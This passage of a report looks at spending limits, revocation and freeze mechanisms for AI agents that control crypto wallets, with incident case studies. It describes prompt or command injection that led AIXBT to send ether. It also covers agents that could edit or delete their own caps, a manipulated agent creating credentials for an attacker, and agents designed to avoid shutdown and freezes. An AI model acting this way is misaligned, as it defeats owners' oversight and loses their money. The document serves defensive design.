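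The eighth check handles simultaneous requests better than Privy's totals because the engine tests the budget and reserves the amount before it processes another request. If twenty requests for 10 USDC each arrived at once with 10 USDC left in the budget, only one would pass.

AESP's engine has two results, "approved" and "review required". A payment that fails any check goes to the owner's device, where the request expires after 30 minutes by default. The request for a 2,000 USDC deposit would reach the owner, who could approve it. This suits an owner who wants to make exceptions, but the owner could also approve an attacker's payment that had failed a check. A purchase at three in the morning would also go to review, and the request would expire while the owner slept.

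There is no evidence yet of how well AESP works in use. Wang reports 208 software tests, which check that the code follows the design, but no results from real agents or owners. He plans an experiment with 1,000 artificial attacks and 500 legitimate requests, and predicts that the engine will automatically block at least 90 percent of unauthorised transactions. About 950 of the attacks are designed to break one of the eight conditions, so an engine without bugs would catch 95 percent of them all just by following its rules. Passing would therefore be weak evidence that the engine can stop attackers who study the rules first. It is also unclear what "automatically block" means, since the engine sends every request that fails a check to a person.

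AESP depends on the agent being able to reach the signer only through the policy engine. Wang states this assumption, and also assumes that the agent cannot write to the stored rules, budgets or payment history. If it could change any of them, the checks would no longer constrain it.

### Rules in the account or on a server

An owner can put the 50 USDC cap in a smart-contract account, in a policy engine or in both.

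| | In the account's code | In a policy engine |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the owner trusts | the code's developers, anyone who can upgrade it, and the blockchain | the provider's staff and software, and anyone whose login can edit the rules |
| What the rules can use | amounts, payees, functions and times, and prices from a feed | all of these, plus scam lists, simulations and a person's judgement |
| Cost | network fees for setting up, changing and running the rules | no network fee for a check or a refusal, though the provider may charge |
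| Privacy | anyone can read limits and totals stored on the blockchain | the provider sees the rules, and the public sees only the payments |
| Speed of change | one transaction, which takes seconds or minutes | as fast as the provider saves the change |
| If the provider is offline | the cap holds, and the agent can pay if it has its own session key | the engine approves nothing, so the agent can't pay |

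According to Coinbase's *Update policy*, a change to one policy applies to every account that uses it. An owner with forty agents sharing a policy can therefore quickly block a dishonest seller for all of them. But if the owner mistakenly enters a cap of 500 instead of 50, all forty agents get the wrong cap at once.

An outage stops payments, which is usually the safer failure for an agent that buys data. It is worse for an agent that has to repay a loan before a deadline. An engine that allowed everything when its checks were unavailable would avoid that problem but give attackers a reason to cause outages.

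Using both makes sense because they have different weaknesses. The account's code can't assess a new seller, and someone who takes over the provider or steals an administrator's login could remove the engine's rules. The owner could give the agent's session key a cap of 100 USDC per 24 hours in the account, let the provider keep that key, and set the engine's cap at 50 USDC. The engine would handle the seller list and the questions. The owner could raise or lower the engine's cap, up to 100 USDC, without sending a transaction.

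If an attacker then bypassed the engine, the account would limit the loss to 100 USDC per period, or 200 in quick succession around a reset. With the engine alone, the attacker could take all 5,000. The benefit depends on keeping the owner key away from the provider, because an attacker who got both keys could raise the cap in the account.

Using both a policy engine and on-chain rules doesn't prevent every failure. A bug in the account's code can let an attacker take money without the engine's signature, and neither cap detects a dishonest seller who charges a normal price. The owner also has to maintain two sets of rules. If an agent has only 100 USDC in a separate account, the balance already acts as the hard cap, so the owner can skip the on-chain rules.

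### Who may raise the cap

A spending limit does not constrain an agent that can edit the policy engine's rules. The same is true of limits set in a settings file or an account's modules if the agent can edit those. An agent that can spend must therefore not be able to change its limit, either directly or through a credential it can read.

According to Privy's documentation on owners and signers, a wallet's owner can add signers and restrict what each may do. Signers can't change the wallet's policies, add other signers or export the key, so an agent should be a signer. Coinbase instead uses permissions on the developer's credential, and editing policies requires the permission to manage them. If a developer turns that permission on for convenience and then gives the credential to the agent, the agent can edit the policies meant to restrict it.

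Sample code can encourage this kind of mistake. In Privy's guide to the 100 USDC cap, the program creates the policy without naming an owner. It uses the same credential to request payments and to delete the policy when the wallet is no longer needed. An agent that could read this credential could presumably delete the cap. Once a policy has an owner, Privy requires the owner's signature for every change, but the developer has to name an owner and keep the owner's key away from the agent.

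Privy also describes an arrangement for apps that need to change wallets while users are offline. The wallet belongs to a group that includes the user and the app's server, and any one member can act for the group. The server's key can then, in Privy's words, "unilaterally update" the wallet's policies. If the agent runs on that server and can read the key, it can raise its own limit without the user's approval.

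By default, Turnkey lets each user create new credentials for themselves. A manipulated agent could create one and pass it to an attacker, who could then send requests from another computer. The agent's spending rules would still apply to the attacker, but deleting the agent's original credential wouldn't stop the requests. The owner can prevent this with a rule that forbids the agent to create credentials.

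Circle also uses its emailed codes to confirm each rule for an agent wallet, so keeping the agent out of the inbox protects the limits too. To change an existing list of payees, the owner must first reset the limits on the blockchain the list applies to, then enter the rules again. The wallet may lack its usual protection between those steps, so pausing the agent first would be sensible.

### Coinbase's Agent Controls

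Coinbase applied the same separation to trading on its exchange, where it holds customers' assets itself. Its service Coinbase for Agents lets a customer's AI agent research and place trades. At the launch in June 2026, Coinbase offered a separate portfolio for the agent and promised exact limits "soon". Coinbase said it aimed to give every agent an isolated subaccount, according to The Block's *Coinbase for Agents sets up dedicated accounts for AI bots to trade*. It released the limits on 11 November 2026 as Agent Controls, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026).

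The Paypers describes three Coinbase controls on an agent's trading. The owner can set a maximum for each trade, such as $100, and a maximum trading volume for 24 hours. Coinbase doesn't execute a trade that would exceed either limit. The third control, auto-stop, halts trading if the portfolio falls by more than a chosen percentage, and only the owner can turn trading back on. Coinbase plans a fourth control that would limit the agent to certain products, such as shares but not derivatives.

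Auto-stop halts trading when the portfolio's value falls by a set percentage, so it can catch losses that volume limits miss. Money spent on data is gone, but a $100 trade normally leaves the owner with an asset worth about $100. An agent can therefore trade a lot and lose little, or lose steadily through small trades that all stay within the limits. With a $5,000 portfolio and a 5 percent threshold, trading stops once the value drops below $4,750. Assets the agent already holds can keep losing value after trading stops. A general fall in prices could also stop an agent that has made no mistakes.

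Coinbase enforces the limits on its servers, and owners set them in the app or on the web, from an account that requires a password and a second factor. Coinbase says an agent therefore can't change its own permissions. That should be true of an agent that only has trading access. It is less certain for one that controls the owner's browser while the owner is logged in, unless Coinbase asks for the second factor again at each change. Users can ask their agent where to find the controls, but opening the app directly is safer because a manipulated agent could link to a fake login page.

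Coinbase leaves the financial risk with the user, including for trades within the limits.

### More approvers and slower changes

Anyone who steals an owner's login can change every rule that the owner can change alone. To guard against this, an owner can require more than one approval. Fireblocks lets a company require approval from any two members of a group, and the signing software from Silence Laboratories can demand at least two approvals before it signs. If an owner registers only two devices and requires both, losing one locks the owner out. A person could instead register a phone, a laptop and a hardware key and require any two of them.

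The number of approvals can depend on what is changing. Ripple's guidance on ranking rules places changes to policies and administrators in a high-risk group, above ordinary transactions. AESP requires a fingerprint or face scan to raise a budget, widen an agent's role or delete the list of payees. Adding one payee needs only a confirmation on the owner's device. That seems too lenient, because an attacker who gets an address onto the list can collect up to the full daily budget without having to raise it.

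Companies can also separate proposing a change from putting it into effect. Fireblocks' *Managing policies via the API* describes drafts for review, but also a way for a program to publish new rules directly. Privy's *Update policy* describes a proposal that takes effect only after the policy's owner authorises it. An agent could safely propose a higher cap this way, as long as it can't also authorise the change.

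A waiting period adds protection when the approval is fraudulent. Suppose a higher cap takes effect only 24 hours after the request, and the engine notifies the owner at once. A thief with the owner's login asks to raise the cap from 50 to 5,000 USDC. Until the change takes effect, the old rolling cap limits the loss to 50 USDC, and the owner has a day to cancel. The thief must not be able to change the notification address or shorten the delay in the meantime, so those settings need the same waiting period. A lower cap should take effect immediately, because the owner may be reacting to an attack.

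AESP has no waiting period for changes to its rules. If a policy engine had one, the owner would also have to trust the provider to enforce it. An owner who worries about the provider could put the delay in the account's code instead, so that even a valid signature couldn't raise the hard cap before the delay ended.

### Delay and approval fatigue

These protections cause delays for the owner. If the agent finds a dataset on sale for 80 USDC until midnight, a 24-hour delay means it misses the offer. The owner could buy the dataset personally, which is reasonable if this happens once a month, but if it happens every day, the cap is too low for the job.

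AESP's target allows the engine to stop or question up to 5 percent of legitimate requests, which could mean up to 25 interruptions for a budget of 500 small purchases. Wang also considers an attacker who causes 50 requests in 30 minutes so that the owner starts approving them without looking. AESP doesn't yet limit how many requests an agent can send for review. Users of Claude Code approve prompts readily, so an owner would probably read the fiftieth request less carefully than the first.

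The owner can limit how many questions the engine sends. It might send no more than five a day and deny any further requests, or collect new sellers into one list for the owner to review each evening. With an evening review, the research agent would wait several hours to buy from a new source, which does little harm to a week-long project. A price quoted to a trading agent in the morning might be useless by evening, so its owner has to choose between tighter automatic limits and more interruptions.

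A tired owner may also loosen the rules to stop the approval requests, for example by raising the threshold for automatic payments from 20 to 50 USDC and later allowing any seller. Both changes would be properly authorised, so an attacker doesn't need to steal a login if they can get the owner to remove the limits by sending a stream of harmless requests. An increase that expires after the purchase is safer than a permanent one, because the old cap returns even if the owner forgets to restore it.

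## Who can revoke a key, stop a wallet or freeze its funds

Suppose the research agent starts paying strangers. Its owner can stop further payments by revoking the agent's key, but this doesn't recover the money already sent. To recover it, the owner needs someone who can freeze it at the recipient's address, usually the company that issued the token.

### How the owner cuts the agent off

Nobody can revoke the private key of a plain account, so its owner can only try to move the money out before someone else with the key does. An owner who gave the agent a more limited credential can cancel it, and how quickly this takes effect depends on where the wallet checks the credential. Alchemy's *Agent wallets* (2026) compares checks on a provider's server with checks on the blockchain, both of which the company sells.

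When the server checks the agent's requests, the agent works through a session. Alchemy's software creates a key pair on the agent's machine. The owner approves the public key in a dashboard, along with a list of permitted operations and an expiry date. The wallet's private key stays with another company, Privy by default. For each payment, Alchemy's server prepares the data, the agent's software signs it with the session key, and the server forwards the request to Privy only if the session is still valid.

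The owner can end the session from the dashboard or by running `alchemy wallet disconnect`. The server then rejects the agent's next request. This doesn't require a blockchain transaction, so the owner pays no fee and doesn't wait for a block. Alchemy says Turnkey's and Cobo's wallets work in a similar way. At Turnkey, the owner deletes the agent's user, and the enclave refuses every later request made with that user's credential.

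A session key that a smart-contract account checks takes longer to remove, because the rule that accepts it is on the blockchain. The owner signs a UserOperation that uninstalls the key's validator, a bundler submits it, and the key keeps working until a block includes the operation. On Ethereum this may take less than half a minute, but it takes longer if the owner offers too low a fee or the bundler is offline. An attacker who sees the pending operation can also offer a higher fee and make one more payment before it takes effect.

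Revocation can fail. Coinbase's *Revoke a spend permission* describes a command that returns one of six statuses, including "pending", "dropped", "failed" and "complete". The documentation labels the reply "Successfully revoked spend permission", but the status in its sample reply is "pending". A developer who took that reply as confirmation would tell the owner that the agent had lost access when the agent could still withdraw money. The software should wait for "complete" and try again if the operation is dropped.

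The owner also has to pay the fee for the operation. If the agent's key had no limit on fees, the agent may have spent all the account's ether on them, and it can also spend any ether the owner adds. Coinbase's command accepts the address of a paymaster, which can pay the fee instead.

Alchemy advises developers to use a server check as the off switch and keep on-chain rules as a second line of defence. Alchemy sells server sessions, so this advice suits its business, but it is right that a server check is faster. But its server sessions don't cap total spending. They limit which operations the agent can request and how much it can pay in a single x402 purchase. Alchemy's on-chain session keys can cap spending of a token over 24 hours, but they take longer to remove.

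An owner who has to choose between a spending cap and faster revocation should usually prefer the cap. An extra 24 seconds is enough for an attacker to empty an account unless a cap, such as 50 USDC a day, limits the payments. The owner's delay is also likely to be much longer than the blockchain's, since someone asleep at two in the morning may not notice the payments until seven. An owner whose provider keeps the agent's on-chain session key has both protections, because closing the provider session stops new signatures at once.

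### What is left to clean up

Closing a session stops new signatures but doesn't cancel old ones. If the agent has signed an x402 message for 10 USDC and the seller hasn't submitted it yet, the seller can still collect the money while the message is valid. A pending transaction can also go through. Token approvals the agent made remain in the token's contract, and money the agent withdrew to its own address stays there.

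A smart-contract account makes the clean-up easier because one operation can contain several calls. The owner can remove the session key, set the known approvals to zero and send the remaining USDC to a new address together, leaving the attacker no gap between the steps to exploit. Moving the money also protects it from approvals and signed messages that the owner has overlooked, since those apply to the old address.

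The owner needs the right credentials to do any of this. Coinbase's command requires both an API key and the Wallet Secret. An owner who keeps them only on the machine the agent has taken over may be unable to revoke anything, so it is safer to keep a second copy where the agent can't reach it.

### Providers, bundlers and paymasters

A wallet provider that signs for the agent can stop it as quickly as the owner can, even while the owner is asleep. It may act on the owner's instruction, under its own terms of service, or because a court or sanctions authority orders it to. But it can't stop payments signed with an exported key or with a session key that the agent holds itself, and it can't recall a payment that has settled.

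A bundler has limited power to stop a wallet. It can refuse an agent's operation immediately, but the agent can send the same operation to another bundler or submit it from a plain account that holds some ether. A court could order one bundling company to refuse an address without affecting other bundlers. The owner has the same alternatives if a bundler is slow to submit a revocation.

A paymaster can stop paying the agent's fees. An account that holds only USDC then can't transact until someone sends it ether or another paymaster covers its fees. Alchemy warns developers not to treat fee sponsorship as a spending limit, because it determines only who pays the fees, not how much the agent can move.

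### How an issuer freezes a token

Once a payment has settled, the owner can no longer control the money through their wallet. But if the money is in USDC, Circle can still block it, because it is recorded as an entry in Circle's contract.

The USDC contract has a list of blocked addresses. According to Adejumo (2026), in *Circle’s USDC freeze powers face fresh scrutiny after blocked wallets*, only the holder of the "blocklister" role can change this list. Circle freezes the USDC at an address by sending a transaction that adds the address to the list. Once a block includes that transaction, the contract refuses every transfer of USDC from or to the address. Anyone with the private key, including a thief, can still use it to send ether, but not USDC.

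Circle says in its access denial policy that it can block addresses on every blockchain where it issues USDC, but can't block individual tokens. If a thief mixes the research agent's 350 USDC with 10,000 from elsewhere at one address, a freeze covers all 10,350. Adejumo adds that Circle can pause the contract and upgrade its code. A pause would stop USDC for everyone on that blockchain, so it is far too broad a response to an ordinary theft.

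Tether can also block addresses, destroy the USDT they hold and issue new tokens to the rightful owner. COINTURK's *Tether, dondurulan USDT'lerin 1,28 milyar dolarını yeniden ihraç etti* reports that the analysis firm BitOK found people had sent $65.7 million in USDT to 463 wallets after Tether had blocked them, and Tether later destroyed those tokens. An agent that pays a blocked USDT address can lose its owner's money in this way, whereas USDC's contract rejects transfers to addresses blocked for USDC. Software that pays in USDT should check the blocklist before it signs a transaction.

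### Who can ask for a freeze

Circle's policy allows it to freeze USDC on two grounds. One is a threat to the security or reliability of USDC, such as the theft of the key that creates new tokens. The other is a law, regulation or legal order from an authority with jurisdiction over Circle. An agent's payment to a swindler meets neither condition, so the agent's owner would first need to persuade a court or another authority to order a freeze.

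Tether works more closely with police. The Paypers' *Tether freezes USD 1.5 bln in USDT after Binance hack* (2026) reports Tether's statement that it cooperates with more than 360 law enforcement agencies in 73 countries. Tether says it has frozen more than 7 billion USDT in total. In April 2026 it reported $4.4 billion, according to yyctrader's *Tether Freezes $344M USDT in Coordination with U.S. Law Enforcement*.

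Circle has frozen much less than Tether. Using blockchain records up to early 2026, the compliance company AMLBot counted 372 addresses blocked by Circle, holding about $109 million. AMLBot's *Stablecoin Freezes 2023–2025* gives 7,268 addresses and $3.29 billion for Tether, and attributes the difference to Circle's reliance on laws and court orders. In October 2026, a single Circle freeze covered more than seven times the company's earlier total.

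### Less than an hour in October

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. The FBI blames North Korea. The theft is far larger than anything an agent's owner is likely to suffer, but it provides an unusually precise record of how fast issuers can act. The Straits Times' *Over sleepless nights, Binance fought to contain hack* and Mint's *Behind the scenes of crypto’s biggest nightmare* give these times:

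| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| just after 4:00 pm | the hackers start emptying Binance's wallets |
| about 4:20 pm | Binance's security team detects the theft, with more than $1 billion gone |
| 4:38 pm | Taylor Monahan, a researcher at the security group SEAL, contacts Tether |
| by 4:40 pm | more than $6 billion is gone |
| before 5:08 pm | Tether and Circle begin freezing |
| 5:18 pm | Circle announces that it has frozen more than $800 million |
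| 5:25 pm | Tether announces that it has frozen more than $1.5 billion |

Tether therefore took at most 47 minutes from Monahan's message to the announced freeze. Tether says it acted within 30 minutes of the incident, which fits these times only if it counts from her message rather than from the start of the theft.

The hackers had already taken almost everything, but the freezes still worked because most of the stablecoins were at addresses that investigators had identified. Binance and several tracing firms listed these addresses, and Binance contacted the issuers. The hackers had begun to sell USDT on decentralised exchanges, according to Semana's *Posible hackeo a Binance sacude al mundo de las criptomonedas* (2026). Tether couldn't block the assets they received for USDT sold before the freeze.

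IBTimes UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets* cites figures from the tracing firm TRM Labs showing that four issuers froze about $2.67 billion in stablecoins, while the hackers kept more than 420,000 ether and 18,270 bitcoin, together worth about $2.4 billion. Bitcoin and ether have no issuer that could add the hackers' addresses to a blocklist. *How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that by 3 November, Binance put the total frozen or intercepted at $2.85 billion, or 45 percent of what the hackers took.

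Smaller thefts have not brought such quick action. The thieves who stole from the trading platform Drift moved more than $280 million in over 100 transactions in about six hours, according to CryptoRank. The investigator ZachXBT accuses Circle of acting slowly in that case and 14 others since 2022, with combined losses of more than $420 million.

Circle froze 16 wallets that businesses used for daily operations, because of a sealed civil lawsuit in New York. AMLBot's *Circle Froze 16 Business Hot Wallets* reports that one was the contract of a blockchain bridge, which holds money for many users. AMLBot suggests that neither the firm that traced the money, nor Circle, nor the court had checked who was using the address.

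Both cases follow from Circle's written policy, which accepts a court order as grounds for a freeze and doesn't mention reports of theft, though critics see a contradiction between them. The Binance freeze is harder to explain, because Circle's chief executive said the company acted "in coordination with law enforcement", which may not mean it was obeying a legal order. CryptoRank notes that Circle's terms of use give the company more discretion than the policy does. Circle can evidently act within an hour when it chooses to, so an owner can't predict from the policy alone whether it will.

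### Getting frozen money back

A freeze keeps stolen money from moving further but doesn't return it to the victim. Under its policy, Circle may lift a block once the relevant authority confirms that the order no longer applies or the security problem is over. Circle unfroze one of the 16 business wallets only after a public outcry. The Block's *Circle unfreezes one of 16 blacklisted USDC wallets following backlash* (2026) reported its release on 25 March, when the others were still frozen.

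Tether rarely lifts a block. It has removed 3.6 percent of the addresses it ever listed, according to *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?* by EMM Legal, a law firm that advises on such cases. According to BitOK, Tether later released 19 percent of the USDT it froze on Ethereum between May 2024 and May 2025, and 1.2 percent of what it froze the following year. Part of that drop may be temporary, because the more recent freezes have had less time to end.

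These numbers don't show how many victims recovered their money, because Tether can destroy frozen tokens and issue replacements without lifting the block. Tether said in November 2026 that it had reissued $1.28 billion to victims and law enforcement, less than a fifth of what it had frozen. Victims must first prove ownership, which can take months or years of police work and court proceedings. COINTURK cites a Bloomberg report that Tether's lawyers had mentioned fees of up to 20 percent in some cases. For the owner of a research agent who has lost 350 USDC, legal costs alone would probably exceed the loss.

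A freeze can also affect an honest owner. Suppose the agent sells research and receives 10 USDT from a stolen batch. If investigators connect its address to the theft, Tether could block the owner's entire USDT balance there. An agent that accepts payments from strangers should therefore receive them at a separate address. Owners who use a custodial wallet face a similar risk from one another if the provider keeps their money at a single address. Circle says it may object to an order to freeze such an address if it judges that the freeze would threaten its stablecoin.

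### Exchanges where the money arrives

Thieves often want to convert stolen crypto into ordinary money, and many send it to an exchange such as Binance to do so. An exchange holds its customers' assets, so it can block withdrawals without any power over the blockchain. It can do this as soon as it recognises that a deposit is stolen, either on its own judgement or at the request of police or a court.

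Exchanges can hold deposits of bitcoin and ether as well as stablecoins, which makes them especially useful where no issuer can freeze the funds. But this only works if the thief sends the funds to an exchange that cooperates. Marino and Juels list the alternatives, which include mixers, which pool many users' coins to hide where each came from, and exchanges in countries with little regulation. A decentralised exchange is a set of smart contracts and may have no staff who can hold a deposit.

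An exchange can also suspend deposits and withdrawals for all its customers at once. Binance did this during the October theft, as Geo News' *Crypto platform Binance confirms major hack, more than $2.5bn frozen* (2026) reported, and on 31 October it promised to restore withdrawals the next day. An owner who kept an agent's reserve money on Binance couldn't have used it to refill the agent's wallet during the suspension.

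The Straits Times reports that the hackers also benefited from automatic refills, which kept replenishing the accounts they had emptied with Binance's own funds. An owner who tops up an agent's account automatically should switch that off first.

### A freeze by the blockchain itself

In principle, a blockchain's validators could refuse a thief's payments in any asset. A single validator can do little more than delay a payment, because the next one can include it. Keeping the payments off Ethereum for good would require a large majority of validators to cooperate.

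Some networks built on top of Ethereum allow emergency changes to their contracts. On Arbitrum, a group called the Security Council can make these changes. It used this power in April 2026 after a hacker stole $292 million from Kelp DAO, a crypto investment service, and left part of the money on Arbitrum.

Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes how the council froze 30,766 ether held by a hacker. Messages from Ethereum reach Arbitrum through a contract called the Inbox. The council replaced the Inbox's code with a version that had an extra function, used that function to move the ether out of the hacker's account, and restored the old code. It did all this in one transaction, so nobody else could use the function. Only a vote of Arbitrum's token holders can release the ether from its new address.

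The frozen ether was worth about $71.1 million, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026), or 24 percent of the amount stolen. Arbitrum's notice dates the freeze to 11:26 pm on 21 April, but The Block had reported it 23 hours earlier, so it must have happened on the evening of 20 April, about two days after the theft. In the Binance case, the council took 8,426 ether and 74.6 million of Arbitrum's own ARB tokens about four hours after the theft began.

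The April freeze started a dispute about whether anyone should be able to freeze funds. ForkLog's *Arbitrum freezes 30,766 ETH amid probe into Kelp hack* (2026) reported that Arbitrum defended the freeze by saying law enforcement had helped identify the hacker. The newsletter Cryptopolitan called the freeze appropriate in practice, but also "the one thing it was not meant to do". Many people use a blockchain because money there moves only with the holder's signature. A council that can move a thief's ether without that signature can move anyone's, so users have to rely on its members to be honest and careful.

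The power also exposes the council to lawsuits, since a court can order much less from a network whose operators can't move users' money. Coin Insider's *Arbitrum Vote Could Return Frozen Binance Hack Assets* reports that Binance asked for its assets back on 5 November, and that on 18 November a court in Abu Dhabi issued an injunction naming the Arbitrum Foundation among the parties holding frozen assets. Token holders were due to finish voting on the return on 4 December, but the proposal bars anyone from delivering the assets while a court order forbids it. Binance has promised to cover, without a limit, the legal costs of the foundation, the network's developer and the council members.

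For the owner of a small agent wallet, the council is more of a risk to know about than a source of help. It could override the owner's spending limits on Arbitrum, but it is unlikely to declare an emergency over 350 USDC, since the thefts it has stepped in for involved hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Courts, sanctions and the duty to be able to freeze

Courts and sanctions authorities work through people and companies with control over the funds, such as the wallet provider, the issuer or the exchange, because they can't edit a ledger themselves. This gives them the widest reach of anyone, but they can't freeze or seize bitcoin in a wallet whose key only a thief holds unless they find the thief or the key.

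Courts are usually slow compared with a theft that lasts 20 minutes. The Abu Dhabi injunction came 20 days after the hack and could only hold assets that others had already frozen. Sanctions authorities can get funds frozen faster because issuers may act before the authorities take any formal step. In April 2026, Tether froze $344 million at two addresses on information from the US sanctions office, OFAC. According to The Paypers, OFAC formally linked those addresses to Iran's central bank a day later.

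In the United States, the GENIUS Act, which became law on 18 July 2025, requires stablecoin issuers to have the technical means to freeze tokens when they receive a lawful order. Such an order can come from a federal agency or a court, and it can also require tokens to be seized or destroyed. It has to identify the tokens or accounts with reasonable precision. Under these rules, a company couldn't legally issue a dollar stablecoin in the US if its contract had no blocklist or equivalent. The Act doesn't give theft victims a right to demand a freeze, so it wouldn't settle the complaints about how quickly Circle freezes funds.

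The Act takes effect no later than 18 January 2027, and several regulators must write the detailed rules. One of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, took comments until 1 May 2026, according to CryptoRank.

The European Union's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation has applied to stablecoin issuers since June 2024. A company that offers people in the EU a token tied to a single currency must be licensed as a bank or an electronic-money institution, so authorities have an identifiable company to give orders to. EU sanctions law separately requires companies to freeze the funds of people on its lists. An issuer needs some kind of blocklist to freeze tokens in other people's wallets.

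### Who can stop which money

The table shows who can stop an agent from spending. It leaves out courts, which can order one of these parties to act. The bitcoin column applies only to wallets that support bitcoin.

| Where the key is | USDC | USDT | Ether | Bitcoin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With an exchange or other custodian | the custodian, Circle | the custodian, Tether | the custodian | the custodian |
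| In a provider's enclave, with no exported copy | the owner, the provider, Circle | the owner, the provider, Tether | the owner, the provider | the owner, the provider |
| On the agent's machine, for a plain account | Circle | Tether | nobody | nobody |
| Session key on the agent's machine, for a smart-contract account | the owner by a transaction, Circle | the owner by a transaction, Tether | the owner by a transaction | no direct equivalent |
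| In an enclave that nobody controls, for a plain account | Circle | Tether | nobody | nobody |

On Arbitrum, the Security Council could also act in each of these cases, except for bitcoin on the Bitcoin blockchain. The table leaves out owners who switch off the agent's machine.

Owners who rely on outside help after a theft are more exposed with ether, because it has no issuer that can freeze it. If an agent pays only in USDC, Circle can freeze stolen tokens, provided the thief hasn't already sold them. An agent that is allowed to trade USDC for ether can remove that option itself, so a rule against such trades helps with recovery as well as price risk.

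### An agent whose key nobody controls

A developer can deliberately build an agent that no one can switch off. Marino and Juels describe a partnership between ElizaOS, a toolkit for building agents, and Oasis, a blockchain network that runs on secure enclaves. The partnership lets developers run agents on the network instead of on their own computers, and the agents can hold cryptocurrency.

In the extreme case, the program starts inside an enclave, generates a private key there and reveals only the address. The developer has no copy of the key, no login and no way to update the program. There is no session to close and no owner key that could remove the agent's access. Marino and Juels warn that there may be "no way in principle to identify or disable the agent".

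Whether that holds for a particular agent depends on what else it needs to run. Whoever operates the machine with the enclave can switch it off. If the key existed only there, this would stop the agent but also make its money permanently inaccessible. On a network with many machines, another operator may be able to run the same program with the same key, so all of them would have to refuse to run it. The agent also has to pay for computing time, and it needs a language model. If it uses a company's model over the internet, the company can close its account. An agent that runs a freely available model inside the enclave doesn't need such an account.

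Circle could also freeze the agent's USDC, which might leave the agent unable to pay for its machines, and an exchange could hold any funds the agent deposits there. Marino and Juels argue that an agent could learn to avoid these controls, for example by choosing an exchange that doesn't check its customers. It could also keep its savings in ether and buy USDC just before each purchase, so Circle would have little to freeze.

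An agent's payments look like anyone else's on the blockchain, and the agent can create a new address at any time. Before ordering a freeze, an authority would have to connect each address to the agent and then find a legal reason to block it. This is easier after a theft with an obvious victim than when an agent keeps running after its developer has lost interest.

The developer can avoid most of these problems before launch by putting the money in a smart-contract account and making the enclave's key a session key that expires every week. The agent can't renew the key itself, so if nobody else does, it loses access to the money without anyone having to find the machine or persuade a company to help.

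Developers of agents that hold other people's money may not want an off switch, because depositors may prefer an agent that its developer can't take over. A developer with the only owner key could remove the agent and take everything. The account could instead require three of five independent people to sign each renewal of the agent's access, and allow them to do nothing else. No one person could then keep the agent running, and the five together couldn't take the money. The account would also need a fixed rule for returning the balance to depositors if the agent's access lapsed, because otherwise nobody could move the money.

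## Losses by agents that erred or were manipulated

A spending limit can block a suspicious payment or reduce it, whereas revocations and freezes come after the payment. A handful of reported losses, most from 2026, allow rough estimates of how much a limit would have saved. The sources often disagree about the amount lost, and sometimes about whether anyone tricked the agent.

### A tip of 52 million tokens

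On 22 February 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde meant to send a stranger a small tip and sent its entire holding of a token instead. It ran on OpenClaw, a program for running personal AI agents. Its owner, whom the crypto exchange MEXC identifies as an OpenAI engineer, described the loss in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, writing as pashpashpash. He had given the agent $50,000 in cryptocurrency, an account on X and access to trading services, and told it to have fun. Strangers then created a token named after the agent, LOBSTAR, and gave the agent 5 percent of the supply, about 52 million tokens.

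The agent got into the habit of sending a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR to people who begged in its replies. Then its session crashed because a tool call's name exceeded 200 characters, and the owner had to start a new session. The agent relearned the habit from its old conversations but did not learn that it already held 52 million tokens. When a man asked for about $320 to treat his uncle's tetanus, the agent bought roughly $300 worth of LOBSTAR and checked its balance only afterwards. It mistook the whole balance for the new purchase and sent everything.

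The owner puts the loss at $450,000, as do Marino and Juels, but ForkLog values the tokens at about $250,000. According to SolanaFloor, the recipient sold them all for around $40,000, probably because he couldn't find enough buyers at the quoted price. MEXC says he sold only part of them. If SolanaFloor is right, the owner couldn't have quickly sold the tokens for $450,000 either.

The intended tip is just as uncertain. It was about $300 according to the owner, $100 according to Marino and Juels, and $4 according to the agent's own later post. MEXC reports a theory that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens and got the decimal places wrong, and says some users suspected a publicity stunt. The owner's explanation is the most detailed, and he had access to the agent's files, but it is one man's account of his own agent.

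He mentions no spending limit. A cap of $100 per transaction would have kept the loss to $100, but by his account it would also have blocked the tip. It would also have blocked the $500 payments the agent made to several people that day for running errands. A $500 cap would have allowed all of these and still prevented nearly 99 percent of the loss, even if the tokens were worth only $40,000. Having the transfer refused might also have led the agent to check its balance again, because the agent wasn't trying to get around anything.

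That cap would have been hard to write in advance because LOBSTAR didn't exist when the owner set up the wallet. A limit on SOL, Solana's own currency, would not have covered it. A rule against unlisted tokens would have stopped the transfer, but it would also have blocked every LOBSTAR tip until the owner listed the token and chose an amount. A cap of 100,000 LOBSTAR would have allowed a $300 tip and limited the loss to less than $900 at the owner's valuation. The owner wouldn't have needed an accurate price to set the cap, since the mistaken transfer was hundreds of times too large. A list of approved payees would also have prevented the loss, but it would have ended the agent's tips to strangers.

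Nobody returned the tokens, but the story attracted traders, whose fees went to the agent. The owner says the agent's wallet ended the day with more than $300,000. An ordinary error, such as overpaying an invoice, is unlikely to bring in similar income.

### AIXBT and the two replies

AIXBT, an agent that posts commentary on crypto markets, sent about 55 ether to an attacker on 18 March 2025. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) puts the loss at about $100,000, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003* puts it at $106,200.

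Sources disagree about whether the agent was manipulated. The Block wrote that the attacker had apparently coaxed it through a series of social media posts, and Marino and Juels call the incident a command injection attack. AIXBT's maintainer said that a hacker had broken into the dashboard used to run the agent and queued two malicious replies, and that this was "not a result of agent manipulation". Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K* reported that the agent's own account seemed to contradict him by posting that it "got baited". But that account also understated the loss, giving it as 30 ether, so its posts are unreliable evidence. The AI Incident Database qualifies almost every detail with "allegedly" or "reportedly".

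In both versions, the agent paid because of text that an outsider supplied. Teaching the model to distrust strangers' posts might stop the attack The Block describes, but an instruction from the dashboard would appear to come from the people who run the agent. A wallet limit could work against both attacks, as long as nobody could change it from the dashboard.

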